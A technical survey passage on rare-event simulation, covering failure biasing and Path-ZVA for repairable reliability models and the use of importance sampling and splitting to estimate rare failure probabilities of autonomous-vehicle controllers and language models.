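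Reijsbergen and colleagues also used Path-ZVA to compare repair policies for the distributed database, in a version where disks take much longer to repair than other components. At ε = 0.01, γ was 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ if each of the nine component types had its own repair unit. A single repairer who repaired processors first did almost as well. If the repairer gave disks priority or repaired components in the order they failed, γ was more than seven times higher, because a second processor or controller could fail while the first was waiting behind a disk. PRISM confirmed the results for the first three policies.

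The other benchmarks come from Carrasco's work. The fault-tolerant database resembles the IBM computing system. Reijsbergen and colleagues ran a balanced and an unbalanced version of it. In the control system, two processing units direct five remote subsystems over two local networks. It has 39 component types and works as long as a working front-end is available and one processing unit can reach every subsystem.

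The table gives each method's efficiency relative to ordinary simulation in estimating the unavailability. This is the squared ratio of the interval widths multiplied by the ratio of the computing times, so a value above 1 is an improvement.

| Method | Database, balanced | Database, unbalanced | Control system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced failure biasing | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| Path-ZVA, distances only | 1,179 | 1,011 | 610 |
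| Path-ZVA, path probabilities | 1,848 | 888 | 3,627 |
| Carrasco's balanced distance scheme | 268 | 285 | 8,113 |

The last row is the least certain. Its computing times come from Carrasco's older experiments on different hardware, and Reijsbergen and colleagues call the comparison at best indicative. Applying their formula to the printed widths and times gives about 1,330, 1,510 and 43,000, roughly five times the values in the table, and they do not explain the difference. With the recalculated values, Carrasco's scheme matches Path-ZVA on the database and far outperforms it on the control system. All the control-system figures are rough, however, because ordinary simulation's interval of ±51% implies that only about fifteen system failures occurred in it.

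Carrasco's scheme has an advantage on the control system because paths that leave Λ make a relatively large contribution there. It computes distances for every state it visits, while Path-ZVA stops biasing at the border of Λ. Path-ZVA's search also took about eight minutes on this model, while the simulation took two.

### Why balanced failure biasing scored so low

The scores of 0.27 to 0.43 are surprisingly low given the 415-fold gain on the similar IBM system. As on the balanced database in the last section, slow cycles outweighed a large reduction in variance. On the unbalanced database, the variance per cycle fell by a factor of about 410, but each cycle took about 1,500 times as long as in ordinary simulation. On the control system, the variance fell by a factor of about 2,900, but each cycle took about 6,900 times as long.

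Since a biasing parameter of 0.5 explains only a small part of such a slowdown, each jump must also have been much slower. One possible reason is that ordinary simulation keeps revisiting the same few states, while balanced biasing constantly enters new ones whose transitions the program must compute. Reijsbergen and colleagues say they had not optimized their code for speed.

Carrasco also found a distance scheme faster than balanced failure biasing when he simulated deferred-repair versions of the database and control system that contain no high-probability cycles. His program tuned the biasing parameters automatically and stopped biasing when the system failed. The distance scheme was adapted to deferred repair and favoured dominant failures only in states where repair was under way. For the same precision, balanced failure biasing took 14 times as long on the unbalanced database, and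 48 and 235 times as long on two unbalanced versions of the control system.

In the table above, the corresponding gap on the unbalanced database is a factor of about 1,000. If it were 14 there too, balanced failure biasing would be at least twenty times as efficient as ordinary simulation. The models are not identical, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the low scores are due more to the settings and the program than to the method. Distance schemes are still clearly better on these systems, but by a factor of tens or hundreds instead of thousands.

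### Newer methods based on fault trees

Engineers often describe a system by a fault tree before anyone builds a Markov chain for it, so the tree is a natural source of information about the distance to failure. Budde, D'Argenio and colleagues (2022) use fault trees for importance splitting, which needs a function that measures how close a run is to failure. An expert usually has to supply that function, but their method derives it automatically for repairable fault trees.

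*Adaptive Importance Sampling Based on Fault Tree Analysis for Piecewise Deterministic Markov* (2024) extends the approach to systems in which physical quantities, such as temperature or water level, change continuously between random failures and repairs. It is meant to speed up PyCATSHOO, a reliability tool from the French electricity company EDF. The ideal sampling distribution again depends on the probability of reaching failure from the current state, called the committor function. But because the state includes continuous quantities, a program cannot list the states and search them for shortest paths as Path-ZVA does. The paper says that substantially reducing the sample size is still challenging for systems with many dimensions.

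## Can failure biasing be applied to a stochastic policy?

Failure biasing works on a Markov chain, and the rare steps in the chain can be component failures or bad decisions. A stochastic policy gives an agent a probability for each action in each state, and a good policy gives harmful actions very small probabilities. Testing such a policy by ordinary simulation is therefore as slow as testing a reliable computer in the same way.

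The weighting also works for any stochastic policy whose action probabilities the tester knows. Relative error often stays bounded too, but the bound can be extremely large if episodes are long or the agent has many actions.

### From components to decisions

Suppose that an agent in state x takes action a with probability π(a|x), and that its environment then moves to state y with probability W(y|x,a). If the policy does not change, the states form a Markov chain with transition probabilities

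P(x,y) = Σ π(a|x) W(y|x,a), summed over the actions a.

*Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) and *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) check policies by applying numerical solvers to this induced chain. As with reliability models, simulation is worthwhile only if the chain is too large for these solvers.

A hypothetical robot on a narrow walkway can be modelled as the earlier system with three identical components, but with different rates. At each step, the robot steers wrongly with probability ε and moves one position further from the centre line. Otherwise it steers correctly and moves one position back, or stays in the centre if it is already there. It falls off when it is three positions out.

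| Reliability model | Policy | Walkway robot |
|---|---|---|
| Component failure | Rare bad action or rare disturbance | Wrong steering |
| Repair | Recovery from its effects | Correct steering |
| State 0 | Standard safe state | Centre line |
| Cycle | Episode, from a standard start to success, failure or a time limit | One trip |
| System failure | The outcome the tester fears | Fall |

The chain is Markovian only if the state includes everything that affects the next action. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) gave language models small tasks such as driving a taxi without running out of fuel. Each prompt described only the current situation, so the number of states stayed manageable. If a language model reads its own earlier output, the chain is still Markovian, but each state is the whole text so far.

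### Why the environment's probabilities cancel

In a reliability model the analyst knows every transition rate, but someone testing a policy often has only a simulator that produces the next state without giving its probability. The test doesn't need these transition probabilities if the simulation changes only the action probabilities.

Let a path ω record the actions a₁, …, a_n as well as the states x₀, …, x_n. Its true probability is a product of factors π(a_t|x_{t−1}) W(x_t|x_{t−1},a_t), one for each step. If the simulation draws actions from altered probabilities q(a|x) instead, its probability for the path contains the same factors W. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, show that these factors cancel in the likelihood ratio, which leaves

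L(ω) = [π(a₁|x₀)/q(a₁|x₀)] × … × [π(a_n|x_{n−1})/q(a_n|x_{n−1})].

In Frozen Lake, one of the tasks that Gross and colleagues used, an agent crosses a grid of ice with holes in it. The agent moves in its chosen direction only about a third of the time and otherwise slides to one side. If a policy chooses "left" with probability 0.001 and the simulation chooses it with probability 0.5, the weight is multiplied by 0.002, whichever way the agent then slides.

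The cancellation also holds if the agent sees only part of the state. *Policy Improvement for POMDPs Using Normalized Importance Sampling* (2013) splits the probability of a history into a factor for the world and a factor for the agent. The tester can compute only the agent's factor, but the world's factor is the same for every policy, so it cancels in the ratio.

The tester has to record the actions. If two actions can lead to the same state, the induced chains' transition probabilities are sums over actions, and W does not cancel in their ratio.

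Changing only the action probabilities is not enough when the environment also makes failure rare. Suppose that a failure requires both a rare action and a rare gust of wind, each with probability ε. The probability that an episode ends in failure, now denoted γ, is then ε². Raising the action's probability to 1/2 gives the failing path a simulated probability of ε/2, so the estimator's second moment is 2ε³ and its squared relative error is about 2/ε. This is much smaller than the 1/ε² of ordinary simulation, but it still grows without limit as ε approaches 0. The path has original order 2 and sampled order 1, which violates the necessary condition in *General conditions for bounded relative error in simulations*.

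The solution is to bias the gusts as well, which requires the tester to know their probabilities. If the policy is deterministic, the gusts are the only thing to bias. Corso and colleagues describe a test of a self-driving car in which the simulation controlled a pedestrian's movements and the noise in the car's sensors. Experts supplied the probability models for both. The car's own decisions then become part of the environment.

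### Known probabilities and recovery from mistakes

Computing the weight requires the probability of every action the agent takes, under both the original and the altered policy. Software that serves language models does not always provide these probabilities. Gross and colleagues ran their models through Ollama, which gave no access to the probabilities of the next token (a word or part of a word), so they fixed the random seeds and checked deterministic policies instead.

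If the probabilities are available, the estimate is unbiased as long as the simulation can produce every possible failure. The same condition applies to reliability models. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) states it for language models.

The theorem for balanced failure biasing assumes that some repair is possible in every state except state 0, but a policy may not be able to recover from every state. After one mistake, an agent may be in an unfamiliar situation where further mistakes are common, or it may retry a failed command repeatedly, which creates a high-probability cycle.

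A time limit can replace the recovery assumption in the proof. The proof used that assumption to control infinitely many long paths, but an episode of at most T steps, with finitely many actions and outcomes, has only finitely many paths. If the simulation gives every action a fixed positive probability and the environment's own probabilities do not vanish with ε, each failing path contributes a term of order at least 2r to the second moment, where r is the order of γ. A finite sum of such terms also has order at least 2r, so the relative error stays bounded whether or not the agent can recover. However, the proof does not usefully limit the size of the bound.

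### What a long episode costs

In an example episode of T = 100 steps, the agent makes an error with probability ε at each step, and the first error is a failure. For small ε, the failure probability γ is about Tε. The simulation raises the error probability from ε to q at every step.

If the first error comes at step k, the agent has acted correctly k − 1 times. The path's true probability is ε(1 − ε)^(k−1), or about ε, and its simulated probability is q(1 − q)^(k−1). The second moment is therefore

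Σ ε² / (q(1 − q)^(k−1)), summed over k = 1, …, T.

This is a geometric series. Summing it and dividing by γ² ≈ T²ε² gives

(relative error)² ≈ (1 − q)[(1 − q)^(−T) − 1] / (q²T²) − 1.

The expression no longer contains the rarity parameter, so the relative error is bounded for any fixed q. But with q = 0.5, the usual choice in failure biasing, it equals 0.5 × 2¹⁰⁰/2,500, or about 2.5 × 10²⁶. Ordinary simulation does better unless γ is below about 4 × 10⁻²⁷.

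To find a better value, write q = c/T. For large T, (1 − q)^(−T) is close to e^c, and the squared relative error becomes

(e^c − 1)/c² − 1.

Setting the derivative to zero gives c = 2(1 − e^(−c)), whose positive solution is about 1.6. With q = 1.6/T = 0.016, the squared relative error is about 0.54. The simulation then makes an error in about 80% of episodes.

| Simulated error probability q | Squared relative error | Episodes for a 5% standard error |
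|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁹ |
| 0.1 | 338 | 135,000 |
| 0.016 | 0.54 | 220 |
| 0.001 | 9.5 | 3,800 |

Setting q too low is far less harmful than setting it too high. At q = 0.5, nearly every simulated episode fails within the first few steps, so the simulation misses later failures. A run of 10,000 episodes typically gives an estimate of around 15ε when the true value is 100ε, with an estimated standard error of only 10 or 15%.

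Even q = 0.016 is not optimal, because it stays the same at every step. Corso and colleagues show that the zero-variance formula also applies to action probabilities if the state and action determine the next state. In this example, the formula sets the error probability to 1 divided by the number of steps left, so it rises from 1/100 on the first step to 1 on the last.

Researchers in reinforcement learning have the same difficulty when they evaluate one policy with data from another. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) explains that the variances of individual steps accumulate multiplicatively in the weight. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) proves that under mild assumptions the variance of the plain weighted estimator grows exponentially with the number of steps. That analysis takes the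 two policies as given, so the average per-step difference between them does not shrink as episodes get longer. Setting q to 1.6/T avoids the exponential growth by making this difference shrink as T rises.

*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* replaces the product of action ratios with a single ratio, which compares how often the two policies visit a state. Liu and colleagues show that such ratios can reduce the variance's growth from exponential to quadratic, but do not always help. In one of their two-step examples, the plain estimator has a variance of 0.12 and the estimator with visit ratios has a variance of 0.2. Visit ratios are also hard to use for rare failures, because the ratio for the failed state is γ, the probability being estimated, divided by the simulated failure probability.

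If an agent recovers quickly, it is better to simulate only its short excursions from normal operation. Suppose the walkway robot has to travel a million steps with ε = 0.001. It leaves the centre line about a thousand times, and each time it falls before getting back with probability about ε², or one in a million. The probability of a fall during the whole trip is therefore about 0.1%. The tester starts each simulated excursion one position from the centre line and raises the probability of wrong steering to 0.5. The direct path to a fall then has simulated probability 1/4, so the squared relative error for a single excursion is about 3, and 1,200 excursions give a 5% standard error for a trip of any length.

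The time between two visits to the centre line is therefore a better analogue of a cycle than the whole episode is. A language model that takes its own transcript as input has no such cycle, because the transcript only gets longer and the model never returns to an earlier state.

### What a large choice of actions costs

Balanced failure biasing gives each of n rare actions a probability of p/n. Suppose that a failure requires k particular rare actions in succession and that this path accounts for all of γ. Its simulated probability is (p/n)^k, so the second moment divided by γ² is

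γ² / (p/n)^k ÷ γ² = (n/p)^k.

For a controller with four rare commands, k = 2 and p = 0.5, this factor is 64, which is manageable. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, chooses among 50,257 tokens at every step, and nearly all of them are improbable. With n = 50,000 and the same k and p, the factor is (100,000)², or 10¹⁰. A 5% standard error would take about 4 trillion episodes, and balanced biasing would beat ordinary simulation only if γ were below 10⁻¹⁰.

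The factor is smaller if several actions are equally dangerous. If 50 tokens would do the same harm at each of the two steps, it falls to (50,000/(0.5 × 50))², or 4 million. Lowering the error rate for a long episode reduces the factor much less. If the two errors can come at any two steps, and the simulation makes errors at the best constant rate, the factor is still about 2n², or 5 × 10⁹.

The equal shares are wasteful because most rare actions are harmless. In a reliability model, a component failure never makes the system more reliable, and the program can use the failure labels to choose which transitions to favour. An improbable word in a text has no such label, and it may be an unusual synonym or the start of a disastrous output. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, point out that a language model's failure may be defined only as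 a yes-or-no property of the whole output, such as whether an agent's commands together deleted important data. In that case, there is no measure of how close a half-finished text is to failure.

The ideal measure would be the probability of failure given the text so far, which is also the ideal guide for biasing component failures. But computing it requires summing over all possible continuations, and Yang and colleagues note that ten tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary already form about 10⁴⁷ sequences. Learning the measure from ordinary runs is also hard, because only about one run in 1/γ fails.

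### One policy instead of a family

Someone testing a single policy has to decide which of its fixed probabilities count as small, and how small, just as a reliability analyst does with one real system.

The rule that Reijsbergen and colleagues use in Path-ZVA, order k for a probability between ε^(k+1) and ε^k, also works for actions, but the result depends on the choice of ε:

| Action probability | Order if ε = 0.01 | Order if ε = 0.001 |
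|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.004 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.00005 | 2 | 1 |

The second action is rare and receives a share of p if ε = 0.01, but it counts as ordinary behaviour if ε = 0.001. For reliability models, Carrasco sets ε to the largest failure rate divided by the smallest repair rate, which works because there is a wide gap between failure rates and repair rates. The corresponding ratio for the walkway robot is ε/(1 − ε), so the method works as well there. The token probabilities of a language model can spread over many orders of magnitude without a gap, in which case any threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Reijsbergen and colleagues also mention the option of giving every transition order 1, but this would not separate errors from recoveries.

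Some policies do belong to a natural family. Many learned policies score each action and choose it with probability proportional to e^(score/τ), where τ is called the temperature. If we define ε as e^(−1/τ), an action whose score is 3 below the best is ε³ times as likely as the best one. The gap in scores is then the action's order, though it is usually not a whole number. As the temperature falls, every action except the best becomes rarer in the way the theorems assume. But the limit describes the agent as the temperature approaches zero, and the tester wants to know how often it fails at the temperature its users will run.

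### Which guarantees survive?

The estimate is unbiased for any policy with known action probabilities, whether it has four actions or 50,000, provided that the simulation can produce every failure the policy can. This does not depend on ε, on recovery or on labeling the dangerous actions correctly.

Bounded relative error is useful for policies that resemble a repairable machine. Such a policy has a small set of recognizable errors, and a few of these errors are enough to cause a failure. Its episodes are short, or it returns quickly to a standard state. If the environment has rare disturbances of its own, the tester must be able to bias those too. A controller that occasionally issues a wrong command fits this description, so the theorems on confidence intervals apply to it. For a long text from a language model, the relative error may be bounded in theory, but by the two calculations above,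 the bound is so large that a useful estimate would need an impractical number of runs.

Without a useful bound, a narrow confidence interval can be as misleading as it was for simple failure biasing in the example with types A and B. Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021) prove a similar result in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*. Their system fails if a normally distributed disturbance is either very high or very low, but the simulation is centred on the high values.

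Defensive importance sampling, which Corso and colleagues describe, limits the damage. Before each episode, the program decides at random whether to run the original policy, with probability α, or the altered one. If L is the usual product of action ratios, the weight of a failing episode becomes

L / (αL + 1 − α),

which can never exceed 1/α. The environment's probabilities still cancel, and the second moment is at most γ/α. With α = 0.1, the tester therefore never needs more than about ten times as many episodes as ordinary simulation. In the 100-step example with q = 0.5 and ε = 10⁻⁶, this lowers the squared relative error from 2.5 × 10²⁶ to at most 10⁵. Ordinary simulation achieves 10⁴, and setting q to 0.016 achieves 0.54.

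## What have rare-failure estimates of learned systems shown?

Researchers have applied importance sampling to simulated cars, aircraft controllers and language models, and most report that it is ten to several thousand times more efficient than ordinary simulation. None proves that the relative error stays bounded for the system under test. Several of the methods produced many failures but missed an entire type of failure.

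### How missed failures led to a weaker promise

In the two-sided example from Arief and colleagues, the system fails if a standard normal disturbance is above t or below −kt. The simulation centres the disturbance on t instead of 0.

With t = 4 and k = 1, the true failure probability is 6.3 × 10⁻⁵, and each side accounts for half of it. Half of all simulated runs fail on the high side, while the simulated probability of a low-side failure is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶. With 10,000 runs, the estimate is therefore almost certain to be about half the true value, with an apparent standard error of about 2%. The true relative error per run is about 3 × 10⁷, compared with 126 for ordinary simulation.

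The output looked the same when simple failure biasing missed the type-B path, but the cause was milder because the method at least made that path more frequent. The shifted normal distribution instead makes low disturbances 50 billion times rarer than they really are.

The size of the error depends on k. If t is large and k is above 1, the low side contributes almost nothing, and the typical estimate is nearly right. With t = 4 and k = 0.5, nearly all failures are on the low side, and the typical estimate is about 700 times too low.

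Arief and colleagues found this error in an experiment with two separate failure regions. They used the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly adjusts a sampling distribution to resemble the failures found so far. With a single normal distribution, the method found only one region and its estimates were about 50% too low, although the reported relative error was usually below 5%. A mixture of two normal distributions did well. The reference values came from 50,000 samples drawn with full knowledge of both regions.

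Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation guarantees only that, with high probability, its estimate is not below the true value by more than a chosen fraction. The estimate may be too high. The number of runs needed grows only polynomially in log(1/γ).

1. Run a pilot simulation and record which disturbances caused a failure.
2. Assume that if a disturbance causes a failure, any disturbance at least as extreme in every coordinate does too. Everything milder than a safe pilot run is then also safe.
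3. Train a neural network to separate safe disturbances from failures, and shift its threshold until everything it classifies as safe is provably safe. The remaining region contains every true failure.
4. Find the most likely points of that region and sample from a mixture of normal distributions centred on them.

If the pilot run misses a kind of failure, the result is a looser upper bound rather than an underestimate. The second step resembles the reliability model's assumption that returning more components to service never breaks a working system. Both let the analyst infer the outcomes of cases that nobody has simulated.

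Arief and colleagues also tested a car that follows a human-driven one for 60 seconds. The car's controller was the Intelligent Driver Model, a fixed rule rather than a learned policy, and the simulation biased 15 random accelerations of the car in front. Ordinary simulation produced no crashes, so there is no reference value for the crash probability. They calculate that checking whether this probability is below 10⁻⁸ would take 1,000 runs, or about 400 seconds of computing, instead of 3.7 months of ordinary simulation. They say the task only comes close to satisfying the assumption in the second step, so the guarantee does not strictly cover it.

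### Crashes in simulated traffic

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) estimated crash rates by changing how the surrounding vehicles drive. The natural probabilities of those vehicles' manoeuvres come from recorded human driving. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) had already found that it was enough to add a few hostile manoeuvres at selected moments and have all vehicles drive naturally otherwise.

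In the 2023 work, a neural network learns which manoeuvres to make and when. It trains only on critical states, where, by a conservative measure, a crash is possible within about a second. On a 400-metre stretch of two-lane highway, this discards 99.8% of the steps. A step of natural driving multiplies the weight by 1, so the weight does not accumulate over the whole trip as it did in the 100-step example.

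The reference crash probability for that stretch is 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ per trip, estimated from 234 million trips in natural traffic. The biased traffic raised the crash frequency to 3.2 × 10⁻³ per trip. Reaching a 90% confidence interval of ±30% took 91,000 biased trips on average, compared with 190 million natural ones, a 2,100-fold reduction. About 290 of the 91,000 trips end in a crash, but their weights are so uneven that they give only as much precision as about 30 equally weighted crashes.

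Feng and colleagues also compared the weighted rates of four types of crash, such as rear-end and sideswipe, with the rates in natural traffic and found that they agreed within the precision of the experiment. Few such studies check this directly for missed failure modes, but the check is coarse because the 234 million natural trips contain only about 37 crashes. A type of crash that made up 2% of the total would have had a nearly even chance of not appearing in those trips.

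Their theorem on variance concerns the training of the network and does not bound the relative error of the crash estimate. The results suggest that the relative error is not bounded in practice either. If it were, the saving would grow in inverse proportion to the crash probability per trip. In seven highway experiments, with trips from 400 metres to 25 kilometres, that probability varied about a hundredfold, but the saving stayed between 900-fold and 2,300-fold. Longer trips also change the problem in other ways, so the experiments do not isolate the effect of rarity.

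In one experiment, the network trained on trips generated by its own current policy. Crashes became substantially more frequent during training, yet the estimated crash rate was too low, which is the main danger of simple failure biasing. Feng and colleagues explain that the best policy for collecting training data is nearly the inverse of the one being trained, so it concentrates on what that policy rarely samples. A network that learns only from its own crashes gets little information about the kinds of crash it rarely causes. They solved the problem by collecting the data with a fixed policy.

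Finally, they drove a real car on two test tracks, where it reacted to virtual vehicles. The estimates reached ±30% after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, while natural traffic would have required 25 million and 21 million. Running that many tests to obtain a reference value is impossible, so the intervals depend entirely on the variation among a hundred or so tests and would not reflect any kind of crash that those tests missed.

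The weights also cannot correct a wrong model of human driving. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, from the same research group, says that such tests require an accurate simulator and that people might drive differently around an automated car.

### Controllers with more than one way to fail

Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, tested four automated systems by biasing random disturbances, such as sensor errors or a pedestrian's movements. Like failure biasing, their method sets probabilities separately for each state, but it learns them. They compared it with the cross-entropy method, which used the same distribution in every state, and with the reinforcement-learning method of Corso and colleagues.

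The reference values come from ten million ordinary runs of each system. The last three columns give the average error relative to the reference and the spread over ten trials of 50,000 runs each.

| System | Steps | Reference | Cross-entropy | Corso and colleagues | Delecki and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | 20 | 1.96 × 10⁻⁵ | −54% ± 5% | −41% ± 28% | −4% ± 6% |
| Car at a crosswalk | 100 | 5.90 × 10⁻⁵ | −22% ± 11% | −26% ± 55% | −2% ± 13% |
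| Aircraft collision avoidance | 40 | 2.23 × 10⁻⁵ | −18% ± 50% | −91% ± 10% | −5% ± 27% |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | 200 | 6.59 × 10⁻⁵ | +63% ± 175% | −91% ± 45% | +6% ± 10% |

The pendulum can fall left or right. The cross-entropy method learned to push it only one way, so it missed about half the failure probability. Its ten trials agreed closely, so repeating the experiment would not have revealed the error.

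The new method sampled both directions, and its remaining error of 4% is smaller than the reference value's uncertainty of about 7%. The spread of its estimates implies a lower variance than ordinary simulation, by factors ranging from about 12 for aircraft collision avoidance to 280 for the pendulum. These gains are only rough estimates because they come from ten trials.

No theorem guarantees that the method finds every kind of failure, or even that its estimate has finite variance. The method draws disturbances from normal distributions with a learned mean and variance. If the original disturbances are also normal, a learned variance below half the original can make the variance of the estimate infinite, as sampling from an exponential distribution with a doubled rate does in Heidelberger's example.

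An older approach biases only the conditions in which an agent starts. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) uses a learned predictor of the probability f(x) that an agent starting in condition x will fail. If P(x) is the original probability of starting in x and Q(x) is the probability used in simulation, each starting condition adds P(x)²f(x)/Q(x) to the second moment. The sum is smallest when Q(x) is proportional to P(x)√f(x). The zero-variance formula also biases every later step, so it uses the failure probability itself instead of its square root.

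The method replaces the square root with an adjustable exponent to make the sampling less sensitive to errors in the predictor. A smaller exponent keeps the sampling closer to the original distribution. But if the predictor assigns a dangerous starting condition a failure probability of zero, the simulation never samples it, whatever the exponent.

### Rare outputs of language models

If a language model always chooses the most likely next token, all the randomness is in its input. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often random input makes a small model produce a particular token. They used models with one, two and four layers and eight kinds of random input. The reference values, between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, came from 2³² (about 4.3 billion) runs, so those near 10⁻⁹ are based on only about four occurrences.

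Each method had 65,536 runs. One importance sampling method changed the probability of each input token separately, according to how much the token raised the model's score for the target. The other took a random walk through whole inputs, so it could account for combinations of tokens. The first did better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones. Both beat ordinary sampling, which almost always returns zero with this many runs.

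Wu and Hilton measure the gain by the accuracy of the estimates, not by the number of runs saved. They score an estimate q of a true probability p by p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, which is about 6.7 if the estimate is ten times too low and 1.4 if it is ten times too high. This score is undefined for an estimate of zero, and many estimates were zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of the other target tokens. The scores therefore show that the estimates carry information about the true probabilities, but not that the unadjusted estimates have sound confidence intervals. A tester with a new system would have no true probabilities to fit the formula to.

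Wu and Hilton acknowledge that importance sampling will probably return zero if inputs that cause the behaviour are hard to find. They also point out that the failures people worry about involve long outputs, not single tokens.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to a fixed question when it samples its tokens at random. For Llama-3.1-8B, the most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of 313 test questions, but for 74% of them, at least one of 10,000 random answers was harmful.

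They sampled answers from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then weighted each answer by its probability ratio. To limit the weights, they could mix the altered model's token probabilities with the original ones, or return to the original model after a set number of tokens. If the original model has a share α in the mixture, each token's ratio is at most 1/α. With α = 0.5, ten mixed tokens can give a weight of up to about 1,000, and a hundred can give up to about 10³⁰. The defensive method in the last section chooses between the models once per episode, so its weight is at most 2 at the same α.

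Angell and colleagues report that their estimates match those from 10,000 ordinary answers per question with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They say 500 samples are enough to estimate a probability on the order of 10⁻⁴. At that probability, however, 10,000 ordinary answers contain only about one harmful answer on average. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that estimates from ordinary answers are unreliable for very low probabilities, and they left out questions for which none of the 10,000 answers was harmful.

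Angell and colleagues conclude that small changes in wording can change the risk by orders of magnitude. For the model Phi-4, they estimated the risk at 5.0 × 10⁻¹² for one question and 1.5 × 10⁻³ for a paraphrase of it. Ordinary sampling supported their highest estimates for paraphrases, but it cannot confirm an estimate of 10⁻¹², so the much lower estimates are unchecked. An estimate that low could also mean that the altered model hardly ever gives the kind of harmful answer that the original model is most likely to give. They used a tenth of the questions to select one altered model for all of them, so it may suit some questions poorly.

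The estimator is unbiased for whatever the judge labels harmful, but no theorem bounds its relative error. The judge is a language model, and Angell and colleagues name its mistakes as another source of error.

### Extrapolation and splitting

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure the probability p that each question in a small test set produces a certain behaviour, then forecast the highest such probability in a much larger set, without using likelihood ratios. If the largest probabilities follow a Gumbel distribution, a standard distribution for extreme values, then −ln(−ln p) rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of questions. They fit the line to the ten highest values.

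Suppose the worst question in a hundred has p = 10⁻⁶ and the worst in a thousand has p = 10⁻⁴. The tenfold increase in the number of questions has multiplied ln p by 2/3. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the forecast for the worst question's p is about 0.002 in ten thousand questions and 0.02 in a hundred thousand.

In most of their experiments, p was the probability of one specific harmful text, which they could calculate directly from the token probabilities. They checked the forecasts against sets of up to 90,000 questions. For misuse, forecasts from 900 questions to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the set sizes they tried for misuse, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, and 34% were too low. Because each line is fitted to only ten values, the forecasts are sensitive to the choice of test questions. They also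 assume that later questions come from the same distribution.

More runs shrink the sampling error in importance sampling, but they do not shrink the error in an extrapolation if the tail's shape differs from the assumed one. Extrapolation can, however, forecast a failure that no sample contained. Wu and Hilton also tested an extrapolation method that splits a model's internal activity into two parts, treats them as independent, and recombines n samples into n² artificial ones. It did better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling.

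The two approaches can also be combined. Jones and colleagues suggested importance sampling as a way to measure p for each question with less computation. Angell and colleagues later used their own importance sampling estimates for 30% of 7,725 paraphrased questions to predict the worst risk among the rest.

Some of the newest work uses importance splitting instead. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) pause a set of partly written answers at intervals and group them by how likely they seem to end in failure. The program copies answers in sparse groups and drops some from crowded ones, keeping each group's total weight the same. Since the tokens keep their original probabilities, no product of likelihood ratios builds up over a long answer.

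The estimate is provably unbiased for any grouping, and under certain conditions its distribution provably approaches a normal one as the number of answers grows. This supports confidence intervals for a fixed failure probability, given enough answers. Unlike bounded normal approximation, it does not show that the same number of answers would be enough for a rarer failure. With a poor grouping, the estimate can still miss failures that begin with harmless-looking text.

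*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies splitting to a model's internal activity. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), which covers probability estimation and error analysis, describes the field as still at an early stage.

### Links to reliability engineering

None of these methods uses failure biasing itself. Delecki and colleagues and Wu and Hilton cite no work on it, and Feng and colleagues cite none in their main reference list. Their connections to reliability engineering are the general theory of rare events and a few researchers who worked in both fields.

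Arief and colleagues cite Juneja and Shahabuddin's survey of rare-event simulation, and L'Ecuyer and colleagues for the concept of relative error. A follow-up, *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021), cites Tuffin and Ridder's work on probabilistic bounded relative error. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (2021) cites an adaptive importance sampling method for Markov chains that Juneja helped develop. Angell and colleagues used the cross-entropy method to choose their altered model and cite a tutorial on the method by de Boer, who also worked on Path-ZVA.

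Other similarities seem to have arisen independently. Feng and colleagues use an easily computed measure of closeness to a crash to decide where to intervene, much as Carrasco used failure distance. *FIRE* (2022) is even closer to failure biasing, because its rare events are server failures. In each state it raises the probability of a failure and corrects for the change. But it does this to train a policy that decides where to run and back up computing tasks, not to estimate a failure probability. If servers failed at their natural rate during training, the resulting policy might undervalue backups.

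Balanced failure biasing gets its guarantee by giving every failure transition a fixed minimum share of the probability. These methods have no general counterpart to that rule. A tester can apply it only to kinds of failure that she can list in advance. Listing them would have been easy for the pendulum, and pushing it left in half the runs and right in the other half would have prevented the cross-entropy method's error. Nobody has a comparable list for a language model's harmful answers.
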